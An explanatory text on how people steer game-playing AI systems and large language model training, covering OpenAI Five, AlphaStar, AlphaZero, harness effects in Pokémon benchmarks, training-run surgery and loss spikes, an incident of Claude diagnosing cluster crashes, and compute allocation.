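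The match against OG was also short. One of OG's players, N0tail, said afterwards that his team would surely win at least one game out of five, and would win "very very reliably" if it could play 50. Irpan, who quotes this, expected that once enough people could play, somebody would find a trick that worked.

OpenAI tested this by letting anyone play OpenAI Five from 18 to 21 April 2019. Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games and that the program won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of these wins, the human team had abandoned the game, sometimes right after choosing heroes. Without those games, the program won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

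The 42 losses are more informative than the win rate. Twenty-nine teams beat the program, and one of them won ten games. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* attributes that team's streak to split-pushing, which means attacking in several places at once instead of meeting the enemy in one large fight. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, told Vice's *We Will Win* that winning teams avoided fair fights and exploited every weakness they could find, including some in the scripted parts. So N0tail was probably right that good players could learn to beat the program repeatedly, which a two-game match could not have revealed.

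### AlphaStar's speed and view of the map

StarCraft II is a war game in which each player builds bases and commands many units in real time, so giving orders faster is a large advantage. In January 2019, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reported that its program had beaten two professionals, Dario Wünsch (known as TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), by 5–0 each. All the games used one map and one of the game's three races, which was not TLO's specialty. The program also received data on every visible unit on the map at once, whereas a human has to move a camera to see them.

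DeepMind argued that speed had not decided the games. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Five days later, the company clarified that TLO's rapid-fire keys had inflated his figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined what the players used their actions for. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar's fastest five seconds averaged 495 actions per minute and MaNa's averaged 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by flicking between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, with every action precise and useful. In games between professionals, Korzekwa found that peaks in combat were usually between 200 and 350, and he could not confidently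 identify any above 450. AlphaStar's peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed had probably decided the games, though he thought this was harder to prove than many critics did.

The other complaint was about the camera. On the day of the announcement, MaNa beat a new version that had to move a camera as humans do. A reader of *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) suggested that a fairer headline would give two scores, 10–0 without the camera and 0–1 with it. A single game is weak evidence, particularly as the new version had trained for only seven days, half as long as the one that beat MaNa in December. DeepMind replied that the camera version was almost as strong in its internal ratings. Those ratings were reasonable evidence about the camera, but not about the bursts of speed in battle.

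DeepMind changed the terms for its next test, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. AlphaStar now had to use a camera, and it could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, including camera movements. Each action can count as up to three on the game's own counter, so the cap allowed at most 264 AlphaStar actions per minute, or 792 on the counter. AlphaStar played all three races under an anonymous account on the official online server, which chose the maps and opponents. It finished above 99.8% of ranked players.

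The new cap reduced the peaks. When AlphaStar played the Terran race, its highest rate was 571 effective actions per minute, compared with 873 for human players, but its average of 183 was slightly higher than their 174. These figures do not separate combat from the rest of the game, so they do not fully resolve Korzekwa's objection.

Vinyals and colleagues also measured the effect of the limits in smaller training experiments. A version that had learned only by imitating humans beat the game's strongest standard built-in opponent 96% of the time without the camera and 87% with it. Halving the cap on actions barely changed the program's rating, from 1,540 to 1,536, while removing the cap lowered it to 1,392. The researchers suggested that a program without a cap may spend its training perfecting small manoeuvres instead of learning varied strategies. The result shows that a cap need not make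 a program weaker. However, it comes from games between programs, so it does not show that speed was unimportant in the first matches.

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed idea of fairness in real-time matches between humans and computers. They developed the conditions with professional players and staff of Blizzard, the game's publisher. TLO helped to set the cap and considered the resulting games fair, but he is also a co-author of the paper. The anonymous account also had a drawback, because opponents who did not know they were facing AlphaStar could not study it and return with a plan. The researchers say their test did not measure how well the program would withstand such preparation, which OpenAI's public test had measured.

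### AlphaZero against Stockfish

In December 2017, DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, had beaten Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. DeepMind had chosen the settings for both sides. Critics objected to several of them, and the company ran the match again in 2018 on different terms.

| | 2017 match | Main 2018 match |
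|---|---|---|
| Thinking time | One minute for every move | Three hours per side, plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's processing | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Stockfish's memory for positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Endgame tables for Stockfish | No | Yes |
| Opening book for Stockfish | No | No |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to the fixed time of one minute per move in a statement that Pineta reposted in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical positions and spend extra time on them, and the fixed time made that work useless. The 2018 match fully resolved this objection by letting Stockfish divide three hours freely among its moves.

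Another objection was that Stockfish had too little memory. It stores positions it has already examined in a table, which its threads also use to share results. A contributor to the forum thread *Alpha Zero* criticised one gigabyte as far too little for a program searching some 70 million positions per second. In 2018 Stockfish had 32 gigabytes, along with the endgame tables, so this complaint was much weaker.

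The objection that Stockfish played without an opening book took more work to address. Stockfish normally uses one, whereas AlphaZero had in effect learned its openings during training. According to chess24, DeepMind released 100 games in which both programs started from openings used in the Top Chess Engine Championship. AlphaZero won that match, and DeepMind reported another win over a version of Stockfish with a strong book. These results mostly resolve the objection.

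AlphaZero won the rerun by a smaller margin, although ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* called the result roughly the same. If a side takes a share *s* of the points, with half a point for a draw, its advantage in Elo rating points is 400 × log₁₀(*s*/(1 − *s*)). AlphaZero took 64% of the points in 2017, an advantage of about 100 Elo points, and 57.45% in 2018, an advantage of about 52. The slower pace may explain some of this fall, because strong programs draw more often when they have more time per move. In 2018 AlphaZero still won about 26 games for each one it lost.

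The programs still ran on different hardware in the rerun. AlphaZero used four of Google's specialised AI chips, which Stockfish could not use, and Stockfish used ordinary processors, on which AlphaZero would have been very slow. The rerun shows that AlphaZero on its chips was stronger than a well-configured Stockfish on a large conventional computer, but not which program makes better use of equal computing power.

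### Language models and their harnesses

To play a video game, a language model needs a harness that turns the game into text or images, stores notes on what has happened and sends the button presses. In 2025, developers began streaming models playing Pokémon, a role-playing game that takes a person dozens of hours to finish, and viewers compared the models.

*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* explains why comparisons of the two models' play were unreliable. Google's Gemini seemed far ahead of Anthropic's Claude, with about 68,000 actions in its current run against Claude's 215,000. But Gemini's harness gave it more detailed text labels and a text version of the map, which mattered because both models were bad at reading the game's screen. The developer of the Gemini stream asked people not to treat it as a benchmark, because the models had different tools and information.

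He also changed the harness during the run, in public view. He said he gave no walkthroughs, and that the closest he came to a hint was telling Gemini that it had to talk to one character twice to get a key. Claude's developers had made similar refinements before their stream began. IBM's team had also changed Deep Blue between games of a match, but Pokémon's main story has no human opponent with a reason to object. A viewer who wants to know what the model did unaided has to rely on the developer's account.

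Researchers have to hold either the model or the harness fixed to separate their effects. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) did this in *The PokeAgent Challenge* for the opening part of Pokémon Emerald, up to the first major opponent. Their harness supplied a route-finding tool, a way to look up game knowledge, and helper agents for battles, puzzles and checking whether a goal was complete. When the history grew too long, the harness summarised it. The model still made the plan, but software worked out each step of a walk across the map.

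| Player | Time to finish the section |
|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Average human | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash, organisers' harness | About 2 hours 24 minutes on average |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, organisers' harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |
| Leading models without a harness | Made practically no progress |

With the same harness, the choice of model changed the time several-fold. The harness made an even larger difference, since without one the models wandered or repeated actions that had already failed. General-purpose coding harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, did not solve the problem, because the models lost track of their progress. Newer models have since replaced those tested and would probably be faster, but a score on a game like this still reflects both the model and the harness.

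The organisers' rules for entrants also mattered. The winning team in their 2025 competition finished in 40 minutes 13 seconds. It used a language model to break the task into parts and write a script for each, then trained a small, fast neural network on the scripts and improved the network by reinforcement learning. The best entry in which a language model played throughout took 1 hour 29 minutes. The rules allowed both approaches, but we can learn much about how well a language model plays only from the second.

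The clock mattered as much here as it had for Stockfish. The game kept running while a model computed its next action, so slow models lost time even when they chose well. The team that came fifth by time used the fewest actions, 649 against the winner's 1,608, and would have won if the organisers had ranked entrants by actions. For battles between programs, Karten and colleagues found that the usual limit of 60 to 90 seconds was too short for language models and added a setting with almost unlimited time.

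Public arenas reduce some of these problems by running every model under the same published conditions. Karten and colleagues run a permanent server where anyone's program can battle the others. Kaggle's Game Arena, which opened in August 2025 with a chess tournament between language models, gave every model the same text description of the board and no access to a chess program. A model that repeatedly proposed illegal moves lost the game. The organisers could instead have given each model a list of legal moves, and some of the weaker models would have lost fewer games.

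## Choosing the method and steering the training run

A team has to decide how its program will choose actions long before anyone agrees the terms of a contest. If the program learns, the team must also decide when to intervene during training. Between Deep Blue and the programs of the late 2010s, designers increasingly left playing knowledge to learning algorithms. Training runs also became so long and expensive that teams had good reason to repair a run in progress instead of starting again.

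### Deep Blue's handmade evaluation

The chips in the 1997 version of Deep Blue recognised about 8,000 features of a chess position, such as a certain piece on a certain square or a king with poor pawn cover. The evaluation function added up the values of the features it found. According to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the team created or tuned the large majority of these features and values by hand.

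The rook evaluation shows how detailed this work was. A rook is usually stronger on a file with no pawns in its way. For each file, the chip looked up one of 192 table entries for each side. The entry depended on whether an enemy pawn stood on the file (2 cases), what else blocked or guarded it (4), whether the side had a pawn of its own there (2), how many of its rooks were in front of its own pawns (3), and how close the file was to the centre (4). Benjamin had the idea of giving the rook about half the value of a clear file if the pawn in the way was in a position to capture an enemy pawn, since the capture might open the file later.

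One automated tool varied the weights of selected features and flagged any feature whose weight never settled, which suggested that the feature needed more context. The team redesigned several of the flagged features, including the one for rooks. A second automated tool led the team to raise the weights for the pawns sheltering a king. This is probably the change that Hsu remembered as having gone too far, although the three designers cite some evidence that it improved Deep Blue's play.

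The team could adjust the weights at any time, but it could not add a feature once the chips existed. An earlier machine, Deep Thought 2, could not recognise bishops of opposite colours, which make a draw much more likely. Its designers worked around this in software, which slowed the machine down and caused errors in its search. The choice of features was therefore nearly irreversible, and the team had to make it months before the match.

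The handmade opening book was small, at about 4,000 positions. Benjamin wrote most of it with help from three other grandmasters, and Deep Blue checked every position overnight. Outside the book, the program used statistics from 700,000 grandmaster games, which could raise a move's score by as much as half a pawn if strong players had often chosen it with success. The team also kept a small "override" book, which allowed the kind of last-minute change Kasparov suspected before game six. But Campbell, Hoane and Hsu write that none of their preparation aimed specifically at Kasparov came up in the 1997 match.

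The team made its most important choice of method after the 1996 defeat. It concluded that Deep Blue already searched well enough, and spent most of the next year improving how it evaluated positions. The team designed a new chip with over 8,000 features, up from about 6,400, many of them in response to faults that Kasparov or Benjamin had exposed. It made few changes to the software that divided the search among the chips, although that software was inefficient. Indirect evidence suggested that the full machine was about 8% efficient in sharp positions and 12% in quiet ones, so its 480 chips did the work of roughly 38 to 58 perfectly coordinated ones.

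This was probably the right choice. Campbell estimated that the last two minutes of a search might add a single move by one side, which implies that tripling the useful computing power would have deepened the search by about one such move. But misjudging a king or rook could spoil the program's play at any depth it could reach. The rematch result can't confirm that the choice was right, because the team also more than doubled the number of chips.

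### From human games to learned rules

This approach failed in Go. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the game is so subtle that no scientist found rules of thumb good enough for a strong program, so the program had to learn from data.

AlphaGo first learned from people. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe training a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it could predict the expert's move 57.0% of the time. The handmade features they gave it for each position helped only a little, since it scored 55.7% without them. The network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and the new version won more than 80% of its games against the original.

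AlphaGo also needed a network to estimate who was winning. The researchers first trained one on complete human games, but it memorised the results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. They realised that successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share one result, so they generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each. The two errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. They also kept the network that imitated humans to suggest moves during the search, even though the self-play version was the stronger player. They presumed that humans consider a wider range of promising moves.

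AlphaGo Zero was trained without human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, report that the program also dropped the handmade features, merged the two networks into one and stopped using fast random games to judge positions. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) note that the program played 4.9 million games in those three days and nobody intervened. The only knowledge of Go people supplied was the legal moves, a scoring rule and a limit of 722 moves per game.

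AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists everything the researchers gave the program about each game: the rules, a way of representing the board and moves, the typical number of legal moves (which set how much the program experimented), and a maximum game length. They used almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go.

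DeepMind also removed an automated approval step when it developed AlphaZero. In AlphaGo Zero, a new version of the network was used to generate training games only if it won at least 55% of its games against the best earlier version. AlphaZero always used the latest version, without this test.

MuZero went further, because its search did not use the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that AlphaZero's search had used the rules to compute the position after each move, list the legal replies and recognise the end of a game. MuZero instead used a neural network that learned to predict what the search needed. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and also learned 57 Atari games.

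MuZero still depended on the rules in other ways. It trained on games played under them, and it received the list of legal moves for the actual position on the board, though not for positions it considered during search. The designers also gave it the last 100 positions in chess, compared with eight for AlphaZero, so that it could predict draws correctly. They presumably chose 100 because of the 50-move rule, which covers 50 moves by each side, so the choice relied on their knowledge of the rules.

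| | Deep Blue, 1997 | AlphaGo, 2016 | AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, 2017 | MuZero, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a position | About 8,000 features, mostly tuned by hand | Learned, plus fast random games | Learned | Learned |
| Human games | Handmade opening book and 700,000 grandmaster games | 30 million positions | None | None |
| Rules used in the search | Programmed | Programmed | Programmed | Learned, except for the legal moves in the current position |
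| Goal, type of network or chip, search method, scale | People | People | People | People |

The last row covers fewer decisions than the first, but each has a much wider effect. For AlphaZero, people set the goal by scoring a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. They chose the network's design and a search of 800 simulated lines of play per move during training. They also decided to train for 700,000 steps, using 5,000 of Google's AI chips to play the games and 64 more to adjust the network.

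These decisions also required different knowledge. Deep Blue's team needed a grandmaster who could explain why a move was bad, while AlphaZero's needed researchers who could tell that a network was memorising its data or that a search was too narrow. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, machine-learning researchers rather than chess players now had the relevant specific knowledge, and the decision rights moved to them as well.

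### Changing OpenAI Five during training

DeepMind could leave AlphaGo Zero alone for three days because Go does not change and the program was finished when training began. OpenAI's main training run for Dota 2 lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. The team kept altering the program throughout, because Valve, the game's publisher, kept releasing new versions and because OpenAI was still adding parts of the game to the program.

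Berner and colleagues write that Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor set the research direction for the whole project. At the start, team members who knew the game wrote the reward function, the formula that scores the program's play. They gave points for things like collecting resources as well as for winning, and later made only small changes to the formula.

Changing a program during training is difficult because a neural network's parameters fit one particular design. They are stored in matrices, tables of numbers whose dimensions depend on the network's number of inputs and internal units. If a team adds an input, the old matrix has the wrong shape, and filling the gaps with random numbers sends noise through the rest of the network. The program then plays badly, and training makes large corrections that destroy what the program had learned. Teams usually restart training from scratch instead.

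OpenAI's alternative, which it called surgery, was to build a network with the new shape that played exactly as the old one did, and then continue training. Suppose one unit computes 2*a* + 3*b* from two inputs, and the team wants to add a third input, *c*, such as the time until a monster reappears. The new unit computes 2*a* + 3*b* + 0*c*, which gives the same output as before whatever the value of *c*. If the new information is useful, training will gradually change the zero to another number.

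When the team added units inside the network, it gave each one random incoming weights but set its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new units had no effect on the later layers at first. The incoming weights had to be random because identical units would receive identical corrections and remain copies of each other.

This trick did not work for the largest change. In August 2018, the team doubled the part of the network that carries information from one moment to the next, raising the total from about 44 million parameters to 157 million. That part's outputs become its inputs a moment later, so the team could not keep the new units from affecting the network without also making them identical. Instead, the team used small random weights and found, by trial, the largest weights that did not noticeably lower the program's rating.

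Changes to the game needed a different method. The team introduced a new rule or action into a few of the training games and slowly raised the share to 100%. It did this because of an early failure with "buyback", which lets a player pay to bring a dead hero back immediately. A script had handled this decision. When the team handed it to the network in every game at once, the network used buyback badly, and the program began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which everyone did the same. Introducing changes gradually let the team watch the rating, go back if it fell, and try again more slowly.

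After each surgery, the team also ran training for several hours with the learning rate set to zero, so that the training procedure could update its running averages without changing the model. The older versions used as practice opponents needed the same surgery because they had to run on the new code.

The team performed more than twenty successful surgeries, about one every two weeks, and many others failed. Berner and colleagues give a dated list of 15 entries, several of which combine more than one change. The last one listed moved the program to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against OG. OpenAI could not have trained a strong program for that version from scratch in time.

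People also adjusted the training settings during the run, because OpenAI could not afford to test them separately at full scale. These experiments did not always go well. In the last days before the matches of August 2018, the team thought the program was probably not good enough and repeatedly changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction, hoping for a sudden improvement. The program lost both games. The team later called this kind of frantic search "designing skyscrapers", after the shape of the graph, and concluded that human intuition under time pressure is a poor way to choose such settings.

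### The Rerun experiment

After beating OG, OpenAI trained a second program from scratch to find out how much surgery had saved. This run, called Rerun, used the final version of the game and the final network architecture from the start. The team changed only four settings during the run, following a simplified schedule based on what it had learned from the first run.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
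| Duration | About ten months, including 180 days of training | About two months, from 18 May 2019 |
| Compute used to adjust the network | 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days by the match against OG | 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days |
| Changes to the network or game | More than twenty surgeries | None |
| Result | Beat OG 2–0 | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The figures leave out playing the training games, which took more computing than adjusting the network did. Rerun was still improving when OpenAI stopped it.

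Rerun used about a fifth of the compute and produced a much stronger player. OpenAI did not know the final settings in June 2018, and it discovered many of them by making changes and watching what happened. Most of the extra compute was used to find those settings, so human intervention did not simply waste it.

Berner and colleagues compare the original run with restarting training after each of twenty changes. At two months per restart, the project would have taken 40 months instead of ten. They call this comparison naive because a team that had to restart for every change would have made fewer changes. A fairer comparison is with a team that saves up its changes and restarts every two months. That team could have trained five complete programs in ten months for about 750 petaflop/s-days, almost exactly what OpenAI used. Surgery therefore saved compute only if the project needed more than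 about five fresh starts.

Its larger benefit was probably that OpenAI learned faster, because it always had a strong program on which to test the next idea. Some ideas only matter at a high level of play, and a team that restarted every two months would have had to wait weeks to find out whether one of them helped.

The original program levelled off at a lower standard than Rerun, which shows that the interventions also reduced its quality. Berner and colleagues do not isolate the cause. One possible cause is leftover parts from abandoned experiments. Early in the run, the team tried varying how selfishly each hero played and gave the network 128 numbers to represent this. The team soon dropped the idea, but the numbers stayed because surgery could not easily remove parts. Much later, someone found that setting all 128 to zero made the program win about 55% of its games against the unaltered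 version. Random changes to the same numbers always made it worse, and the team could not explain why setting them to zero helped.

Restarting training with the final settings can lose an accidental benefit of the original, gradual changes. This seems to have happened once with Divine Rapier, a powerful item that a hero drops on dying, so the enemy can pick it up. When the team repeated the training with the item available from the beginning, the program's skill fell once it began to use the item, and the problem disappeared when the team banned it. In the original run, the program encountered the item only after the heroes had learned to value the team's reward instead of their own, which the researchers suspect prevented the problem.

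### Loss spikes in language models

Companies that train large language models face a similar but more expensive choice between repairing a run and restarting it. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. For each token, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The training software averages this over many tokens. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and a loss of 3 to about 5%.

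The loss normally falls quickly at first and then slowly for weeks. A *loss spike* is a sudden jump in the loss. Sometimes the loss returns to its old path within a few hundred steps, and sometimes the model never recovers. The people in charge can wait, but this wastes expensive computing time if the model doesn't recover. Or they can return to a checkpoint from before the spike and change something, because repeating exactly the same steps would probably produce the same spike.

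Meta's 175-billion-parameter model, OPT-175B, is the best-documented early case, because Meta published the team's logbook. Susan Zhang, who had worked on OpenAI Five, was the first author of the accompanying paper, *OPT* (2022). The run used 992 graphics processors for about two months, and hardware failures alone led to at least 35 manual restarts. When the loss diverged, the team lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint at which certain internal measurements still seemed healthy. The team also tried a simpler training procedure partway through, but switched back when progress soon stalled.

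Google had similar trouble with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. In *PaLM* (2022), Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues report about 20 loss spikes at irregular intervals, none of which had appeared in the smaller models they trained first. Each time, they went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data, and the loss did not spike again at the same point. Over the whole run, they skipped between 4,000 and 10,000 of about 255,000 batches, or roughly 2% to 4%.

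The spikes came from particular combinations of data and parameters, not from bad data alone. When the researchers trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, they saw no spike. Skipping the data worked because it broke up the combination, and the team used the method without knowing why the combinations were harmful. They wrote that the cost of training the largest model had kept them from finding a more principled solution.

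By 2024, Meta needed far fewer manual interventions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that training of its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, stopped 466 times in 54 days on about 16,000 processors. Hardware faults were the main cause, but software handled nearly all of the stops.

| Run | Processors | Reported interventions by people |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | At least 35 manual restarts for hardware failures in about two months, and more for diverging loss |
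| PaLM | 6,144 | About 20 returns to a checkpoint after loss spikes |
| Llama 3 405B | About 16,000 | 3 significant manual interventions in 54 days, and none to correct diverging loss |

The rows count somewhat different things, so they show the direction of progress clearly but not its precise rate. Llama 3 ran on 16 times as many processors as OPT-175B and needed a fraction of the human attention. Meta's staff still changed the mixture of training text during the run, for instance by adding more mathematics and more non-English text. This required deciding what the model should be good at, which software for restarting failed jobs cannot do.

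### More recent training logs

Some developers have since replaced the decision about loss spikes with a rule. The Chinese company Moonshot reported in July 2025 that it had trained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single spike. Training can become unstable when the internal scores that determine how strongly the model relates one token to another grow too large. Moonshot's training software checked these scores and shrank the weights behind them whenever a score passed 100. People chose the threshold before training, much as DeepMind chose in advance when AlphaGo should resign, and nobody had to watch for this problem during the run.

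A training run can also have a fault even when its loss curve is smooth. In October 2025, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, published *The Smol Training Playbook*, a detailed account of how it trained its small model SmolLM3. The loss looked normal, but after a trillion tokens the model was doing worse on tests than an older, smaller model had at the same stage. The team ruled out other causes until it found an error in how the software split the model across processors. Each processor had used the same random seed, so parts of the network started out alike when they should have been different.

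The team restarted training from the beginning, discarding about 9% of the planned 11 trillion tokens of training. Continuing would have saved that compute but risked a permanently weaker model. OpenAI's experience with Rerun supports the decision, because a flaw from early in a run can limit the final result even after later repairs. The decision would have been much harder at 8 trillion tokens, which is a reason to compare a model with its predecessors early and often.

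Marin, an open research project led from Stanford, chose to repair its 32-billion-parameter model after repeated loss spikes in 2025. Smaller remedies, such as skipping the worst updates, had not stopped the spikes. The researchers added a step inside the network that keeps the troublesome scores within bounds, and carried over the rest of the parameters from a checkpoint. The loss jumped at first because the altered network no longer computed quite the same thing, but it soon recovered and the spikes stopped. This was surgery in OpenAI's sense, but without a guarantee that the new network would initially behave like the old one.

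### An AI traces the fault

In all these cases, people diagnosed the problem, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an incident in which Claude did. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster, with little further guidance. Claude examined the running jobs and tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the work would normally take two to three days.

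The engineer made the planning decision to find and fix the cause of the crashes, and decided how much access to grant. Claude made the execution decisions about which jobs to look at and which settings to test. Anthropic does not say who approved the fix for the rest of the cluster.

This is one successful case that Anthropic chose as an illustration. The company puts Claude's success rate on its most open-ended tasks at 76% in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude. An engineer who hands over a live incident can therefore expect a fair number of failures. But failures are easy to notice when the problem is a crash, because it is clear whether the job runs. In this case, Claude could switch the suspect option on and off and see the result within minutes.

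Decisions about a weak or unstable run rarely allow such a test. Hugging Face could check that it had found a real error in its software, but it could only learn whether restarting was worth losing a trillion tokens of training by restarting. Anthropic says people are still better than Claude at recognising dead ends and deciding which results to trust.

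## Allocating computing power

When Deep Blue played Kasparov in 1996, it ran on a parallel machine with 32 nodes, or processing units, although IBM owned a 128-node machine in the same building. Tan told Horgan that the team did not use the larger machine because it was very expensive and all other research in the building would have had to stop. He said the team only wanted to reach Kasparov's level, and would have used 128 or even 512 nodes if it had wanted to be certain of winning.

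Tan was explaining a defeat, so he had some reason to mention that IBM had held back computing power. Still, the decision looks sensible. By Campbell's estimate of how slowly a search deepens with time, four times the computing power would have let Deep Blue see little more than one extra move by one side, and IBM's other researchers would have lost the use of their computer.

IBM chose how much compute to buy, somebody divided it between chess and other research, and the Deep Blue team devoted its share to particular moves. An AI company likewise buys compute and divides it among products, experiments and large training runs, and the people in charge of each run choose how to use their share.

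### How much to buy

Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, about half its revenue. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by October the company had also committed to spend $542 billion to $567 billion on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives a broader total of up to $750 billion, which includes deals to lease computing chips.

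Anthropic can't easily reverse these purchases. Kahn points out that the company must pay for much of the capacity even if it goes unused, while many customers can cut their spending with little or no notice. If sales disappoint, Anthropic will have spare chips for research but less money to pay for them.

Anthropic also depends on competitors for computing power. Its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, build their own AI products, and Anthropic warns investors that these suppliers could put their own needs first. Partly to reduce this dependence, it has begun to arrange its own data centres, with $125.2 billion of rent over five years.

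OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has had a large part in buying its compute. Fortune (2025) quotes Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, who credited his insistence on thinking big for a deal covering about six gigawatts of computing capacity. In a transcript on Versolexis, Brockman recalls that after ChatGPT's launch his team asked how much compute to buy, and he answered "All of it." Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

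### How to spend it on one model

A team with a fixed amount of compute for a training run has to choose between a larger model and more training data. For each token, a model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and the training software does about four more per parameter to calculate how to adjust the parameters. The total is roughly *C* = 6*ND*, where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.

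In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best balance between parameters and training data. They found that a team with more compute should increase both in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens per parameter, or *D* = 20*N*. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which took a similar amount of compute but had four times as many parameters and about a fifth as much training text.

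Suppose a team can use 10²⁵ operations for training, which is the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Substituting 20*N* for *D* gives 10²⁵ = 120*N*², so *N* is about 2.9 × 10¹¹. The team should train a model with about 290 billion parameters on about 5.8 trillion tokens.

The Chinchilla rule gives the best model for a given training budget but leaves out the computation needed to use the model afterwards. Processing *T* tokens for users takes about 2*NT* operations, which equals the training computation when *T* is three times *D*. After about 17 trillion tokens, the model in the example would have used more computation serving users than in training. A team that expects heavy use might halve the parameters and double the data. Training would take the same computation and each answer half as much, and according to the rule the model would be only slightly weaker.

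Developers have moved a long way in this direction, particularly with small models.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | About 15 trillion | 1,900 |
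| SmolLM3 (2025) | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 |

Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only a small fraction of them for each token, which is another way to reduce the computation needed to run a large model. The largest Llama 3 model is a different case. Meta's own experiments put the best ratio for its data at about 40 training tokens per parameter, which shows that the best ratio is not always 20.

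The rule also leaves out reinforcement learning after the main training run. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's first reasoning models needed additional compute equal to 1% to 30% of the compute used to train their base models. Nobody has an equally simple formula for dividing a budget between the two stages.

Researchers can measure how a model's quality changes with size and data, but the people who sell the model know more about how many people will use it. Choosing the model's size requires what Jensen and Meckling call "specific knowledge" from both groups. A training team that decides alone will probably build a model that is too large.

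### Programs that divide their own computation

People set the total time and write the rules for using it, but chess programs have long decided how much time to spend on each move. A program with 90 minutes left for 30 moves might start from an average of three minutes per move. It moves at once if it has only one legal move, and searches for longer if the score of its preferred move suddenly drops, as Deep Blue did before its much-debated bishop move in 1997.

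Reasoning models do something similar when they write out intermediate steps before answering. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. An answer with 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes 40 times as many operations as one with 500, and the model largely determines the length as it goes. Developers train the model to write more on hard problems, but they also cap the length and often let customers choose a level of effort. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began to route each question automatically to a fast model or a slower reasoning model.

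These programs allocate computing power only within limits that people set. People decide how much goes to a chess program rather than other research, or to answering customers' questions rather than next month's training run. Longer answers from reasoning models increase the demand for chips, which makes it harder for people to divide them between customers and research.

### Who divides the compute

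In an autumn 2025 interview with the podcaster Matthew Berman, Brockman described how OpenAI allocated computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Fidji Simo, then in charge of products, divided it between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research divided the research share, and a small team moved chips to new projects as old ones wound down.

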